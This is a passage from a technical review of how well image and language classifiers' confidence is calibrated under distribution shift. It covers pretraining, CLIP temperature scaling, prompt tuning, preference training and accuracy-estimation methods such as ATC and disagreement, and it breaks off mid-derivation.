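Comparing the six models gives some clues about the cause of the underconfidence. The amount of pretraining data is an unlikely cause, because ImageNet-21k and ImageNet-22k both contain about 14 million images, yet ViT behaved like the older models. Architecture does not separate the groups either, since each contains both transformers and a convolutional network. Masked image prediction can't be the only cause, because ConvNeXt was not trained that way. That leaves the rest of the training recipe, including data augmentation and regularization. *Beyond Overconfidence* lists these among the possible causes but does not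 test them separately, and six models are too few to identify the cause by elimination.

### The same designs on medical images

The study then fine-tuned four of the designs, starting from ImageNet-pretrained weights, on four medical imaging tasks: breast ultrasound, skin lesions, retinal scans and chest X-rays. The two convolutional designs, ResNet and ConvNeXt, were more accurate and better calibrated than ViT and BEiT on all four tasks.

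This weakens the 2021 speculation by Minderer and colleagues that architecture played an important role in calibration. Their reason was that the two best-calibrated model families did not use convolutions. *Beyond Overconfidence* suggests that convolutions suit medical images, where signs of disease are often small and local. No controlled experiment has tested either explanation, and the ECE for the breast dataset is imprecise because it has only 780 images in total.

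The medical results also help explain the underconfident models. When the researchers applied 15 kinds of corruption to the skin images, ECE rose along with the error rate for all four designs, including ConvNeXt and BEiT. The models had the same designs and were again pretrained on ImageNet, but the fine-tuning and the task were different, so neither the design nor the pretraining is enough to produce the falling ECE seen on ImageNet photographs. ConvNeXt still had the lowest ECE under corruption, while BEiT's rose least.

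Post-hoc calibration worked about as well on the skin images as on ordinary photographs, but less well on the other three medical tasks. Temperature scaling and its ensemble version were the most reliable methods there, while isotonic regression and splines did better on ImageNet.

### More pretraining data, or any at all

Minderer and colleagues tested the amount of pretraining by comparing BiT models of the same design. More pretraining images made the models more accurate. The table gives their ECE on ordinary ImageNet photographs after temperature scaling:

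| Pretraining images | Smaller model (R50x1) | Larger model (R101x3) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 million | 0.0185 | 0.0272 |
| 12.8 million | 0.0182 | 0.0311 |
| 300 million | 0.0185 | 0.0236 |

ECE hardly changed for the smaller model and showed no consistent trend for the larger one, but the test could have missed a small effect. The researchers used 100 bins of about 400 images each. Even a perfectly calibrated bin of that size would show an average error of about 0.016 at confidence 0.8, so part of every figure in the table is sampling noise.

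These models also differed in pretraining duration, so Minderer and colleagues trained others, holding either the duration or the number of images fixed. The number of images again had little consistent effect. In one comparison, longer pretraining lowered the larger model's error rate from 23.2% to 17.6% but raised its ECE from 0.019 to 0.028.

Hendrycks, Lee and Mazeika (2019) made an early comparison of models with and without pretraining in *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty*. Pretraining on a reduced-size ImageNet lowered the root-mean-square calibration error on unshifted CIFAR-10 images from 6.4% to 2.9%. They argued that pretraining can improve calibration even where it adds little accuracy.

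Roschewitz and colleagues used eight natural shifts to compare networks trained from random weights with classifiers fine-tuned from foundation models. They fine-tuned the image encoders of DINOv2, CLIP, SigLIP and MAE, and for the medical tasks also BioMedCLIP, which was pretrained on biomedical images and text. The fine-tuned classifiers were better calibrated under shift with every post-hoc method tested. The networks trained from random weights were worse calibrated even with the energy-based method and outlier images, one of the strongest corrections for them. Outlier images also improved the calibration of the fine-tuned classifiers, so recalibration was still useful after pretraining.

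The foundation models were larger than most of the other networks, so Roschewitz and colleagues also compared two ViT-Base classifiers, one trained from random weights and the other fine-tuned from DINOv2. The fine-tuned one was better calibrated. Among the networks trained from random weights, the larger ones tended to be worse calibrated. Size therefore does not explain the advantage of the foundation models.

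This control does not remove the effect of accuracy. The fine-tuned classifiers were more accurate, and their advantage was clearest in the Brier score, which also rewards accuracy. ECE improved as well, but a more accurate network has less room to be overconfident. The control may also overstate the benefit of pretraining, because vision transformers usually need a lot of data and perform poorly when trained from random weights on a modest dataset.

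Some of the shifted images may also have been more familiar to the foundation models than to the other networks. Naganuma and colleagues left CLIP out of their main comparison because its training data contain pictures similar to the sketches in DomainNet, one of the eight tasks. A network that learned from sketches during pretraining may be well calibrated on them without being better at handling unfamiliar images.

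### Why the studies seem to disagree

The null result for BiT concerns adding more pretraining data for a task that already has plenty of training data. Even the BiT models with the least pretraining had learned from 1.3 million ImageNet photographs, and the researchers then fine-tuned and tested them on the same collection. Roschewitz and colleagues used tasks with far fewer training images, from about 35,000 photographs of eyes to 272,000 images of tissue. A network that starts from random weights can memorise a small collection and become overconfident, whereas a pretrained network has useful features before it sees the task. Some pretraining may therefore help a lot when labelled data are scarce, while adding more may help little when they are plentiful.

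The BiT figures are also for unshifted photographs after scaling. Naganuma and colleagues found that models pretrained on larger datasets were better calibrated on shifted data, and some of their tasks were small, including one with about 10,000 images. Both findings can be true, because more varied pretraining could expose a network to images more like the shifted ones without changing its calibration on photographs it already classifies well.

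The effect of model size varies in a similar way:

| Study | How the networks started | Test data | ECE of larger networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minderer and colleagues | Mostly pretrained | Ordinary ImageNet photographs | Slightly higher |
| Minderer and colleagues | Mostly pretrained | Heavily corrupted photographs | Lower in most families |
| Naganuma and colleagues | Pretrained | Natural shifts | Lower, except for VGG and MLP-Mixer |
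| Roschewitz and colleagues | Random weights | Source data and natural shifts | Higher |

Larger networks were better calibrated under shift if they had been pretrained and worse if they had not. This could be because a larger network can memorise a small training set more easily. MLP-Mixer was one of the best-calibrated families in the 2021 study, but in the later study it was an exception to the finding that size helped. The difference may be due to the amount of pretraining, since the Mixers in the 2021 study were pretrained on at least 300 million images, while most models in the later study were pretrained on 1.4 million to 14 million.

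The content of the pretraining images may matter as much as their number. In the earlier tests on corrupted satellite images, encoders pretrained on ordinary photographs were better calibrated than those pretrained on satellite or aerial images. Fine-tuning can also change a network's confidence, but Lehmann and colleagues leave open whether it would improve the encoders' calibration under shift.

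## Fine-tuning and classification with language models

How a developer adapts a pretrained model to a task affects the model's confidence as well as its accuracy. Lehmann and colleagues trained only a new top layer on their satellite encoders. Other developers retrain the whole network, adjust only the text that describes the classes, or skip training and ask the model to choose from a list of answers.

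### What adaptation changes in the logits

Most image classifiers compute the logit of class $k$ from a feature vector $\phi(x)$ as

$$z_k = w_k \cdot \phi(x) + b_k$$

Training only a new output layer fits the weights $w_k$ and constants $b_k$ and leaves $\phi$ unchanged, but it can still inflate the logits. With 16 images for each of ten classes and 512 numbers in each feature vector, there are more features than images, so the layer can almost always classify every training image correctly. Training then keeps enlarging the weights unless the developer penalises large ones or stops early.

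Full fine-tuning changes $\phi$ too, so it can also enlarge the logits by lengthening the feature vectors or moving the classes further apart. It may also change the features of unfamiliar images, but there are no training labels for checking whether the change is an improvement.

Little direct evidence shows which of the two is better calibrated under shift. Keeping the encoder fixed doesn't guarantee good calibration, as the blood cell classifiers showed. In the study of ensembles by Kumar and colleagues, the robust models had lower ECE under shift, but training only the top layer was one of several methods used to make models robust, so the result doesn't isolate its effect.

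### Zero-shot classification with CLIP

CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, consists of an image encoder and a text encoder trained together on 400 million captioned images from the web. It can classify images without any training on the task. The developer writes a prompt for each class, such as "a photo of a dog", and the text encoder turns it into a vector that serves as $w_k$. The logit is

$$z_k = 100 \cos(\phi(x), w_k)$$

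where the cosine measures how closely the directions of the two vectors agree. The factor of 100 is the inverse of a temperature that CLIP learned during pretraining, and it largely determines confidence. If the cosines for three classes are 0.30, 0.28 and 0.25, the confidence is 0.88. With a factor of 1 it would be 0.34.

That factor was learned in pretraining for matching images to captions, not for choosing among a developer's class names, so whether it gives calibrated confidences in the second task has to be measured. Minderer and colleagues found CLIP well calibrated in 2021. But in *Enabling Calibration In The Zero-Shot Inference of Large Vision-Language Models*, Levine, Pikus and colleagues (2023) reported that nine CLIP-type models were miscalibrated, some badly.

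### One temperature for every dataset

Levine and colleagues proposed fitting a temperature once for each pretrained model, using labelled ImageNet photographs, and reusing it for every later set of classes and prompts. They tested this on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SUN397, a scene dataset with 397 classes. The table gives average ECE for five of the nine models.

| Image encoder | Pretraining pairs | No scaling | Temperature from ImageNet | Temperature from each test dataset |
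|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 400 million | 0.063 | 0.022 | 0.009 |
| ViT-L/14 | 400 million | 0.067 | 0.014 | 0.007 |
| ViT-H/14 | 2 billion | 0.037 | 0.025 | 0.009 |
| ResNet-50 | 15 million | 0.267 | 0.076 | 0.026 |
| ResNet-50 | 12 million | 0.266 | 0.062 | 0.033 |

The ImageNet temperature lowered ECE for all nine models. Depending on the model, the reduction was between a third and nine tenths of that from fitting a temperature to each test dataset. The best temperatures were all close to 1.55 for one model and close to 1.35 for another, even though the number of classes in the datasets ranged from 10 to 1,000.

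In *An Empirical Study Into What Matters for Calibrating Vision-Language Models*, Tu, Deng and colleagues (2024) extended the test to 35 image-text models. They fitted temperatures on half of the ImageNet validation photographs and tested on the other half, on ImageNet-R and on sketches. Before scaling, the image-text models were not always better calibrated than ordinary ImageNet classifiers. After scaling, their average ECE was 0.05, compared with 0.15 for the ordinary classifiers.

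A temperature fitted on one set of classes also improved calibration on others. Fitting on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, reduced ECE on ImageNet-R and on the sketches. Fitting on broad classes such as "bag" improved calibration on narrow ones such as "backpack", and vice versa, though slightly less than fitting on classes of the same breadth. About 40 to 50 random calibration images gave most of the benefit, even when most classes had no example among them.

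Image-text models are often more accurate on drawings and sketches, which leaves less room for overconfidence. *A Closer Look at the Robustness of Contrastive Language-Image Pre-Training (CLIP)* (2024) therefore compared models of similar accuracy. After scaling on ImageNet, zero-shot CLIP models were better calibrated than fine-tuned versions on both ImageNet and shifted images. A wider follow-up, *Toward a Holistic Evaluation of Robustness in CLIP Models* (2024), found the same pattern.

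On images of everyday postures, *Language as a Label* (2025) found that a shared temperature worked less well for SigLIP than for CLIP-style models. SigLIP is pretrained to score each image-text pair separately, without a softmax across pairs.

A temperature fitted on one set of classes can also increase an already small calibration error on another. In *Open-Vocabulary Calibration for Fine-tuned CLIP*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024) divided the classes of 11 datasets in half and fitted temperatures on one half. Scaling raised zero-shot CLIP's average ECE on the other half from 0.044 to 0.052. About three quarters of that rise came from food photographs, for which the paper prints the same ECE after scaling, 0.083, for both halves of the classes, possibly a copying error. Some calibration sets were also very small, and one had only 20 satellite images.

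### Fine-tuning on some classes and testing on others

Wang and colleagues used the same division to study prompt tuning, which replaces words such as "a photo of a" with a few learned vectors and usually leaves both encoders unchanged. Because the learned vectors precede every class name, training them on some classes also changes $w_k$ for classes with no training images.

The researchers tuned CLIP with seven methods on 16 images per seen class and averaged ECE over the 11 datasets. Two of the methods, MaPLe and PromptSRC, also add learned vectors to the image encoder.

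| Method | Seen classes | Unseen classes | Unseen, with temperature from seen classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot CLIP | 0.036 | 0.044 | 0.052 |
| CoOp | 0.030 | 0.138 | 0.130 |
| CoCoOp | 0.037 | 0.063 | 0.092 |
| MaPLe | 0.028 | 0.058 | 0.067 |
| ProDA | 0.051 | 0.043 | 0.077 |
| KgCoOp | 0.058 | 0.044 | 0.085 |
| ProGrad | 0.058 | 0.042 | 0.103 |
| PromptSRC | 0.038 | 0.038 | 0.068 |

Wang and colleagues summarise the pattern as underconfidence on seen classes and overconfidence on unseen ones. The size of the problem depends on the method. CoOp, the simplest, tripled the ECE on unseen classes. KgCoOp, ProGrad and PromptSRC, which keep the tuned model close to the original CLIP, left the ECE on unseen classes about the same or slightly lower, but two of them had the highest ECE on seen classes.

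Temperature scaling on seen classes raised the ECE on unseen ones for six of the seven methods. Correcting underconfidence on seen classes also raises confidence on unseen ones, where it was often already too high. CoOp's average ECE on unseen classes fell slightly, but there were large changes in both directions, from 0.269 to 0.107 for textures and from 0.183 to 0.252 for flowers.

No single temperature could have corrected CoOp's confidence on both seen and unseen classes. When Wang and colleagues fitted the temperature with labels from the unseen classes, ECE on those classes fell to 0.076, but ECE on the seen classes rose from 0.030 to 0.131.

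FLYP, which fully fine-tunes both encoders with a loss like the one used in CLIP's pretraining, had an average ECE of 0.133 on unseen classes, close to CoOp's 0.138. FLYP was better calibrated than CoOp on textures (0.123 against 0.269) and worse on scenes (0.217 against 0.137). CoOp leaves the encoders unchanged and trains far fewer parameters, but this did not make it better calibrated on average.

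### Preserving the original calibration

Wang and colleagues noticed that tuning moved the text vectors of many unseen classes away from those of the seen classes, and that confidence was higher for the classes that ended up further away. Their correction, distance-aware calibration, uses only the class names:

1. For each unseen class, measure the average distance from its tuned text vector to the five nearest seen-class vectors. Call this $d_{\text{tuned}}$.
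2. Measure the same quantity with the original CLIP, $d_{\text{orig}}$.
3. When the model predicts that class, multiply all the logits by $\gamma = e^{\,d_{\text{orig}} - d_{\text{tuned}}}$.

If tuning raises the distance from 0.6 to 0.9, $\gamma$ is 0.74, equivalent to a temperature of 1.35. The correction lowered CoOp's average ECE on unseen classes from 0.138 to 0.070, slightly better than the single temperature fitted with labels from those classes. It lowered FLYP's average ECE only to 0.104 and made little difference for the four methods whose ECE was already near 0.04.

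Sharifdeen, Shamshad and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Calibrating Prompt Tuning of Vision-Language Models*, change the training loss instead. Let $m$ be the logit of the true class minus the highest other logit, and let $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ be the mean and covariance of the seen classes' text vectors, with $\mu_0$ and $\Sigma_0$ for the original CLIP. The loss is

$$L = L_{\text{CE}} + \lambda_1\bigl(-\alpha\,\overline{m} + \beta\,\mathrm{Var}(m)\bigr) + \lambda_2\bigl(\|\mu-\mu_0\|^2 + \|\Sigma-\Sigma_0\|^2\bigr)$$

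The term $-\alpha\,\overline{m}$ rewards large margins to counter underconfidence on seen classes, whereas label smoothing discourages large margins. The variance term keeps the margins similar, and the last term keeps the text vectors arranged roughly as they were before tuning.

With this loss, CoOp's ECE on unseen classes fell from 0.125 to 0.048, compared with 0.070 for distance-aware calibration. MaPLe's fell from 0.058 to 0.042. CoOp had been overconfident partly because ordinary tuning lowered its accuracy on unseen classes from 74.3% to 68.3%.

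The term that preserves the text vectors seems to account for most of the reduction in calibration error on unseen classes. Sharifdeen and colleagues report that the margin terms alone lowered MaPLe's ECE to 0.051, but their ten individual results average 0.062, about the same as ordinary training on those datasets. Adding the text-vector term lowered the average to 0.045.

The comparison with temperature scaling is less reliable. The new loss and temperature scaling gave CoOp almost the same ECE on seen classes, 0.029 and 0.030. But the reported accuracy is 83.1% with scaling and 81.0% without it. Temperature scaling can't change accuracy, so these must be different trained models. The unscaled CoOp model also had an ECE of 0.064 on seen classes, twice what Wang and colleagues had measured, mostly because of one aircraft dataset.

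CLIP's original confidence can also serve as a reference when the prompt changes for each test image. *Respect Your Zero-Shot Uncertainty* (2026) tested CLIP on four shifted versions of ImageNet. Test-time prompt tuning raised average accuracy from 57.2% to 59.8% but also raised ECE from 0.050 to 0.121. Moving the entropy of the predictions back towards its zero-shot level gave a lower average ECE than temperature scaling fitted on source data, for every adaptation method tested. This works only to the extent that the zero-shot model was calibrated on the new images.

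### BERT and RoBERTa in 2020

For text, Desai and Durrett (2020), in *Calibration of Pre-trained Transformers*, made an early study of fine-tuned models under shift. They used BERT and RoBERTa, language models of about 110 million parameters. They fine-tuned each model on three tasks and tested it on a second dataset for the same task:

- whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither (SNLI, then MNLI, which covers more kinds of writing)
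- whether two sentences mean the same (questions from Quora, then posts from Twitter)
- which of four endings best continues a passage (SWAG, then HellaSWAG, whose wrong endings were chosen to fool pretrained models)

The table gives the results for RoBERTa on the second dataset. The last two columns give the best-fitting temperatures for the source and target data when the network is trained without label smoothing.

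| Source → target | Accuracy | ECE, no scaling | ECE, source temperature | ECE, label smoothing | Best source $T$ | Best target $T$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI → MNLI | 0.788 | 0.036 | 0.015 | 0.045 | 1.16 | 1.25 |
| Quora → Twitter | 0.867 | 0.096 | 0.079 | 0.089 | 1.39 | 2.79 |
| SWAG → HellaSWAG | 0.417 | 0.119 | 0.112 | 0.021 | 1.10 | 2.77 |

On the source data, temperature scaling reduced RoBERTa's ECE from about 0.02 to below 0.01. The source temperature also worked well on MNLI, where the best temperature was nearly the same, but it removed little of the calibration error on the other two targets.

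Label smoothing gave by far the best calibration on HellaSWAG, but it raised the source ECE to between 0.06 and 0.09. This fits the explanation that softer losses mainly lower confidence on all inputs. Temperature scaling then raised the smoothed networks' source ECE in all six cases, even though a temperature fitted to ordinary labels from the same distribution should have corrected their underconfidence. The fitting may therefore have used smoothed labels.

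*Bag of Tricks for In-Distribution Calibration of Pretrained Transformers* (2023) cites a 2021 study by Dan and Roth in which smaller pretrained language models gave more reliable predictions.

### Answer tokens as classes

Newer language models can classify text without a separate output layer. The developer puts the question and the possible answers in a prompt and gives each answer a short code, such as A or B. The model assigns a probability to every token, or piece of text, that could come next, and the developer compares only the probabilities of the codes. *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions* (2026) writes this as

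$$p_T(y \mid x) = \frac{e^{s_y(x)/T}}{\sum_k e^{s_k(x)/T}}$$

where $s_y(x)$ is the average log-probability of the tokens in code $y$. Suppose the model gives A a probability of 0.60, B 0.20 and all other tokens 0.20 together. Restricted to the two codes, the confidence is 0.75, and at $T = 2$ it is 0.63. Averaging over tokens is itself a form of temperature scaling. If every code has $L$ tokens, it has the same effect as summing their log-probabilities and dividing by a temperature of $L$.

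The judge models in the earlier audit wrote probabilities in their answers. A probability stated this way is a different quantity from the token probabilities and may not match them.

### Instruction and preference training

After pretraining, developers usually train a language model to follow instructions and then to produce answers that people or automatic checks prefer. Instruction training typically minimises NLL on example answers, so its optimum is still the true frequency of each answer in those examples. Preference training often uses reinforcement learning, which has a different optimum. Suppose an answer is right with probability $a$, the model gives it probability $p$, and only right answers earn a reward of 1. With two possible answers, the expected reward is

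$$pa + (1-p)(1-a)$$

If $a$ exceeds 0.5, this is highest at $p = 1$, however uncertain the answer is.

Developers usually add a penalty for moving away from the model's earlier probabilities. With a standard penalty (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) of strength $\beta$, the best margin between the two answers becomes

$$m_{\text{new}} = m_{\text{old}} + \frac{2a-1}{\beta}$$

If the model was calibrated before and $\beta = 0.5$, a margin of 1 grows to 1.92 and a margin of 4 to 5.93. Undoing this takes a temperature of 1.92 for the smaller margin and 1.48 for the larger, so a single temperature can remove much of the overconfidence but not all.

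Writing out reasoning before answering can also raise a model's confidence in its answer. Suppose the reasoning leads to answer A in 70% of attempts and to B in the other 30%. In each attempt, the model may give the answer it reached a probability close to 1, even though it chooses A only 70% of the time.

The limited evidence from actual models agrees in direction. Mattei and Loureiro, citing a 2025 study by Nakkiran and colleagues, write that language models are fairly well calibrated after pretraining, but that reinforcement learning and written reasoning both put this calibration at risk. This secondhand summary does not separate the effect of instruction training. The large temperatures that *Safety-Flag* fitted for content moderation are consistent with overconfidence after such training, but differences between ordinary text and moderation could also have contributed.

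### Moving a temperature between tasks

Further fine-tuning on labelled decisions can reduce overconfidence. *Releasing the Inner Jev* (2026) trained open language models to answer questions with fixed options and fitted a temperature for each type of question. Gemma models were overconfident before this training and gained the most from temperature scaling. After training, the fitted temperatures were much closer to 1.

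Many of the temperatures for the trained Qwen models were below 1, and they did not always transfer to a separate test collection, OpenDecisions. The developers therefore replaced every temperature below 1 with 1. This makes calibration somewhat worse on data similar to the calibration set, but avoids raising confidence on other data.

Temperature scaling doesn't always calibrate a model well, even when it is fitted on labels from the target task. *Benchmarking System One decision models against trained classifiers and language models* (2026) fitted temperatures on part of each social-science task and tested them on the rest. Scaling lowered ECE for nearly every model and task, but the specialised decision models still had an ECE of 0.031 to 0.105. Several fits reached the highest temperature allowed, which makes the probabilities nearly equal. The paper attributes this to models whose confidence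 is only weakly related to whether an answer is right, which changing the temperature cannot fix.

Some researchers recalibrate every time instead of testing whether a temperature transfers. *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling* (2026) fits a new temperature for each combination of model and dataset, and argues that this is necessary. It cites Desai and Durrett, whose best temperatures differed widely on two of the three tasks. But fitting a new temperature for each dataset doesn't show how much worse calibration would have been with an old one.

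Changing the prompt or language could also alter the best temperature. *LLMs Are Already Confidence-Aware Zero-Shot Classifiers* (2026) studied token probabilities using one English prompt for each method and dataset, without temperature scaling. It states that its conclusions should hold in other languages but includes no tests of this. Some of its public test datasets may have been in the models' training data, in which case calibration on new text could be worse.

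## Abstaining and estimating accuracy when confidence is miscalibrated

A developer who can't calibrate a network on new data may still be able to use its confidence. If a clinic has time to check 100 scans a day, it can choose the 100 with the lowest confidence. This requires only that wrong answers tend to have lower confidence than right ones. If the clinic instead wants at most 5% errors among the scans it doesn't check, it has to know what error rate to expect at a given confidence. Using average confidence to estimate accuracy also requires knowing this.

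### A perfect ranking with the wrong threshold

In selective classification, a system passes answers below a confidence threshold to a person, and the share it accepts is its coverage. Suppose a ten-class network gives these results on 1,000 source inputs and 1,000 target inputs:

| Confidence | Answers | Source inputs | Target inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | All right | 800 | 600 |
| 0.80 | All wrong | 40 | 300 |
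| 0.30 | All wrong | 160 | 100 |

The ranking is perfect on both datasets, because every right answer has higher confidence than every wrong one. A developer who allows errors in 5% of accepted answers and wants to abstain as rarely as possible might set the threshold at 0.75. On the source, the system accepts 840 answers, of which 40, or 4.8%, are wrong. On the target, it accepts 900, of which 300, or 33%, are wrong. Average confidence matches the accuracy of 0.80 on the source but overestimates accuracy on the target, where it is 0.81 and accuracy is 0.60.

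A confidence threshold can fail even if wrong answers don't become more confident. Suppose it always accepts 80% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones. At 90% accuracy, 2.7% of the accepted answers are wrong. At 60% accuracy, 14% are wrong, because there are more wrong answers to accept.

Recalibrating on source data doesn't solve this. If recalibration preserves the ranking of inputs by confidence and the developer chooses the threshold again, the threshold changes but the system accepts the same inputs.

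Limits on the shift do allow a guarantee. *Certify or Refuse* (2026) assumes covariate shift and that no input is more than $B$ times as frequent on the target as on the source. Accepted errors can then become at most $B$ times as frequent, so

$$\text{target error among accepted} \;\le\; \frac{B \times \text{share of source inputs accepted and wrong}}{\text{target coverage}}$$

Target coverage can be measured without labels. The bound also depends on the assumed value of $B$, and it can be too low if that value is too small. In the example, $B = 2$ would give a bound of $2 \times 0.04 / 0.90$, or 8.9%. But the inputs with confidence 0.80 became 7.5 times as common, and $B = 7.5$ gives 33%, the actual error rate.

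An abstention rule can keep the average error below a limit and still exceed that limit in some settings. *SHIFT-JEV* (2026) tested abstention by language models that make decisions, using 27 combinations of shifted environment and random seed. With one rule for setting the threshold and a 10% limit, the error among accepted answers averaged 4.7% but exceeded the limit in three of the 27 tests. With a 5% limit, the error exceeded the limit in six tests.

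A developer can check accuracy directly with a few labels from the target data. If 59 randomly chosen accepted answers from that data are all correct, the developer can be 95% confident that the error rate among accepted answers is below 5%.

### How well confidence ranks answers under shift

The usual measure of ranking is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. It is 1 for a perfect ranking and 0.5 for a random one. *A Canary in the Neural Mine* (Shin and Kim, 2026) measured it on 77 shifted versions of ImageNet: 75 combinations of corruption and severity, plus ImageNet-A and ImageNet-R. The table gives the average AUROC of softmax confidence and three alternatives.

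| Network | Softmax confidence | Logit energy | Distance from training images | CANARY |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 0.854 | 0.774 | 0.494 | 0.855 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 0.853 | 0.760 | 0.525 | 0.858 |
| EfficientNet-B4 | 0.832 | 0.675 | 0.684 | 0.841 |

For ViT-B/16, AUROC was 0.878 on ordinary photographs, so on average the ranking got only slightly worse under shift. But averaged over all levels of coverage, the error rate among accepted answers was still 5.8 percentage points higher than a perfect ranking would give.

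CANARY, Shin and Kim's method, combines confidence with how typical an image's features are of the predicted class. Its AUROC matched or exceeded that of confidence alone in 379 of 385 tests on five networks, but the average gains in the table are below 0.01.

Energy and distance ranked answers worse than confidence did, although earlier methods used both to adjust the temperature under shift. These results are compatible because each AUROC compares images from one dataset, often with the same corruption at the same severity. A signal that mainly separates corrupted images from clean ones helps little in that comparison.

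Real systems often receive a mixture of familiar and shifted inputs, and a good confidence ranking within each group does not guarantee a good ranking of the mixture. Suppose every right answer has a confidence of 0.9 and every wrong answer 0.8 at one hospital, while at another the right answers have 0.7 and the wrong answers 0.6. The ranking is perfect at each hospital. If the hospitals contribute equally and half of the answers at each are right, AUROC for the combined data is only 0.75, because wrong answers from the first hospital rank above right answers from the second.

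Movahhedrad, Hasani Balyani and Mousavi Davoudi (2026), in *When Does an AUROC Comparison Survive a Change in Population Mix?*, prove that a change in the mix can also reverse a comparison between two confidence scores. Among 595 pairs of uncertainty methods for a language model, they found 66 in which one method ranked answers better within each of four tasks but worse for some mixture of the tasks. Comparisons between four confidence scores were more stable on ImageNet-C. With the corruptions grouped into four families, all 15 comparisons that had the same winner in every family kept that winner under every mixture.

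Temperature scaling hardly changes how inputs rank by confidence. Averaging the predictions of several networks can improve the ranking more because it uses information that a single network's logits lack. In Rabanser and Papernot's tests on CIFAR-100, ensembles of five networks improved the ranking more than any other method they tried.

That comparison used unshifted images. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images and tissue slides from a new hospital, Rabanser and Papernot found that abstention fell further short of what a perfect ranking would achieve, but those results don't isolate the effect of ensembling. An ensemble ranks answers better under shift only if its members disagree more on the inputs they get wrong.

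Some calibration methods damage the ranking of inputs by confidence. Histogram binning creates ties, so a system can only choose among the tied inputs at random. Rabanser and Papernot advise against using histogram binning or vector scaling for abstention, citing a 2024 study in which both consistently lowered AUROC.

### Average thresholded confidence

Average thresholded confidence (ATC), which Garg and colleagues introduced in 2022, estimates accuracy on unlabelled target data without reading confidence as a probability:

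1. Measure the network's accuracy on labelled source data that it did not train on. Suppose it is 90%.
2. Give each source input a score, either its confidence or the negative of its predictive entropy.
3. Choose the threshold $t$ so that 10% of the source inputs, the same share as the errors, score below it.
4. Count the target inputs that score below $t$. If 25% do, predict an accuracy of 75%.

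The inputs below the threshold need not be the ones the network gets wrong. The estimate is the share of inputs at or above $t$, so its error is

$$\text{predicted} - \text{true accuracy} = \Pr(\text{wrong, score} \ge t) - \Pr(\text{right, score} < t)$$

The two terms are equal on the source by construction, and ATC is accurate on the target if they remain equal there. In the ten-class example, 20% of source inputs and 40% of target inputs fall below a threshold of 0.85. ATC therefore correctly predicts a target accuracy of 60%, while the estimate from average confidence is 81%.

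Garg and colleagues compared the estimates with true accuracy on many shifted datasets. They used DenseNet-121 for images and DistilBERT, a small language model, for reviews, and fitted the temperature on source data. The table gives average absolute errors in percentage points, with entropy as the score for ATC.

| Shift | Average confidence | Average confidence, scaled | ATC | ATC, scaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
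| CIFAR-10, corruptions | 16.5 | 11.9 | 4.2 | 3.9 |
| ImageNet, natural | 18.1 | 6.0 | 2.1 | 0.8 |
| ImageNet, corruptions | 24.6 | 8.5 | 2.6 | 4.9 |
| Satellite images (WILDS) | 33.5 | 12.8 | 3.0 | 2.7 |
| Amazon reviews (WILDS) | 8.0 | 2.4 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Living17, same animal subtypes | 18.3 | 10.5 | 3.8 | 4.2 |
| Living17, new animal subtypes | 35.7 | 26.1 | 13.0 | 11.4 |

ATC had lower error than average confidence throughout, and scaling affected it much less. With two classes and confidence as the score, scaling does not affect ATC because it keeps the inputs in the same order. With more classes, scaling can lower or raise ATC's error, and it nearly doubled the error on corrupted ImageNet photographs.

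New subtypes were the hardest case. Garg and colleagues also tried an estimator that subtracts the fall in average confidence from source accuracy. Its error on new animal subtypes was 24.4 points. Fitting a regression to labelled examples of other shifts reduced the error to 13.3 points, still above ATC's 10.2 in the same comparison.

### Where average thresholded confidence fails

Like every accuracy estimator, ATC must fail on some shifts. Garg and colleagues describe a simple two-class model in which ATC succeeds under one shift but can fail under another. The following example adds numbers to their model.

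Each photograph has a shape cue that always points to the true class, with strengths evenly distributed from 1 to 5. The background adds 3 to the true class's margin when it matches the class and subtracts 3 when it does not, so the network is wrong only when the background is misleading and the shape strength is below 3. The score is the size of the margin between the two classes, which ranks inputs in the same order as confidence.

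The background is misleading in 20% of the source photographs. The model misclassifies the half of these with a shape strength below 3, so its accuracy is 90%. A threshold of 1 puts 10% of the photographs below it, which matches the error rate. These are the photographs with a misleading background and a shape strength between 2 and 4.

| Data | Misleading backgrounds | Shape strength | True accuracy | ATC estimate |
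|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source | 20% | 1 to 5 | 90% | 90% |
| Target | 50% | 1 to 5 | 75% | 75% |
| Target with weaker shapes | 50% | 1 to 3 | 50% | 75% |

When only the backgrounds change, errors above the threshold and right answers below it increase equally, so the estimate stays correct. When the shape cues also weaken, every photograph with a misleading background is misclassified. Half of those errors score above the threshold, and no right answers remain below it to offset them, so the estimate is too high.

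*Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026) states that ATC and average confidence both require covariate shift, but the last row of the table shows that this condition is not enough. There, the shape determines the label on both source and target, and every target photograph could also occur on the source, yet ATC's accuracy estimate is off by 25 points.

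Later methods change the score but can have the same weakness. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) combines the predictions of two models, then chooses a threshold on source data as ATC does, so the accuracy of its estimates also depends on that threshold remaining suitable after the shift.

### Disagreement between two networks

Another way to estimate error rate is to train two networks on the same data with different random seeds and use the share of unlabelled inputs on which they disagree as the estimate. Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement*, found that this worked surprisingly well on unshifted images. For ResNets trained on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images from different starting weights, the average error was 33.7% and the average disagreement was 30.7%. Disagreement could have been anywhere from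 zero, if the networks made identical errors, to twice the error rate.

Jiang and colleagues explain the match through calibration. Imagine training very many networks, and let $v_k(x)$ be the share that answer class $k$ on input $x$. The votes are calibrated if, whenever a share $q$ of the networks choose class $k$, that class is correct with frequency $q$:

$$\Pr(y = k \mid v_k(x) = q) = q \quad \text{for every } k \text{ and } q$$

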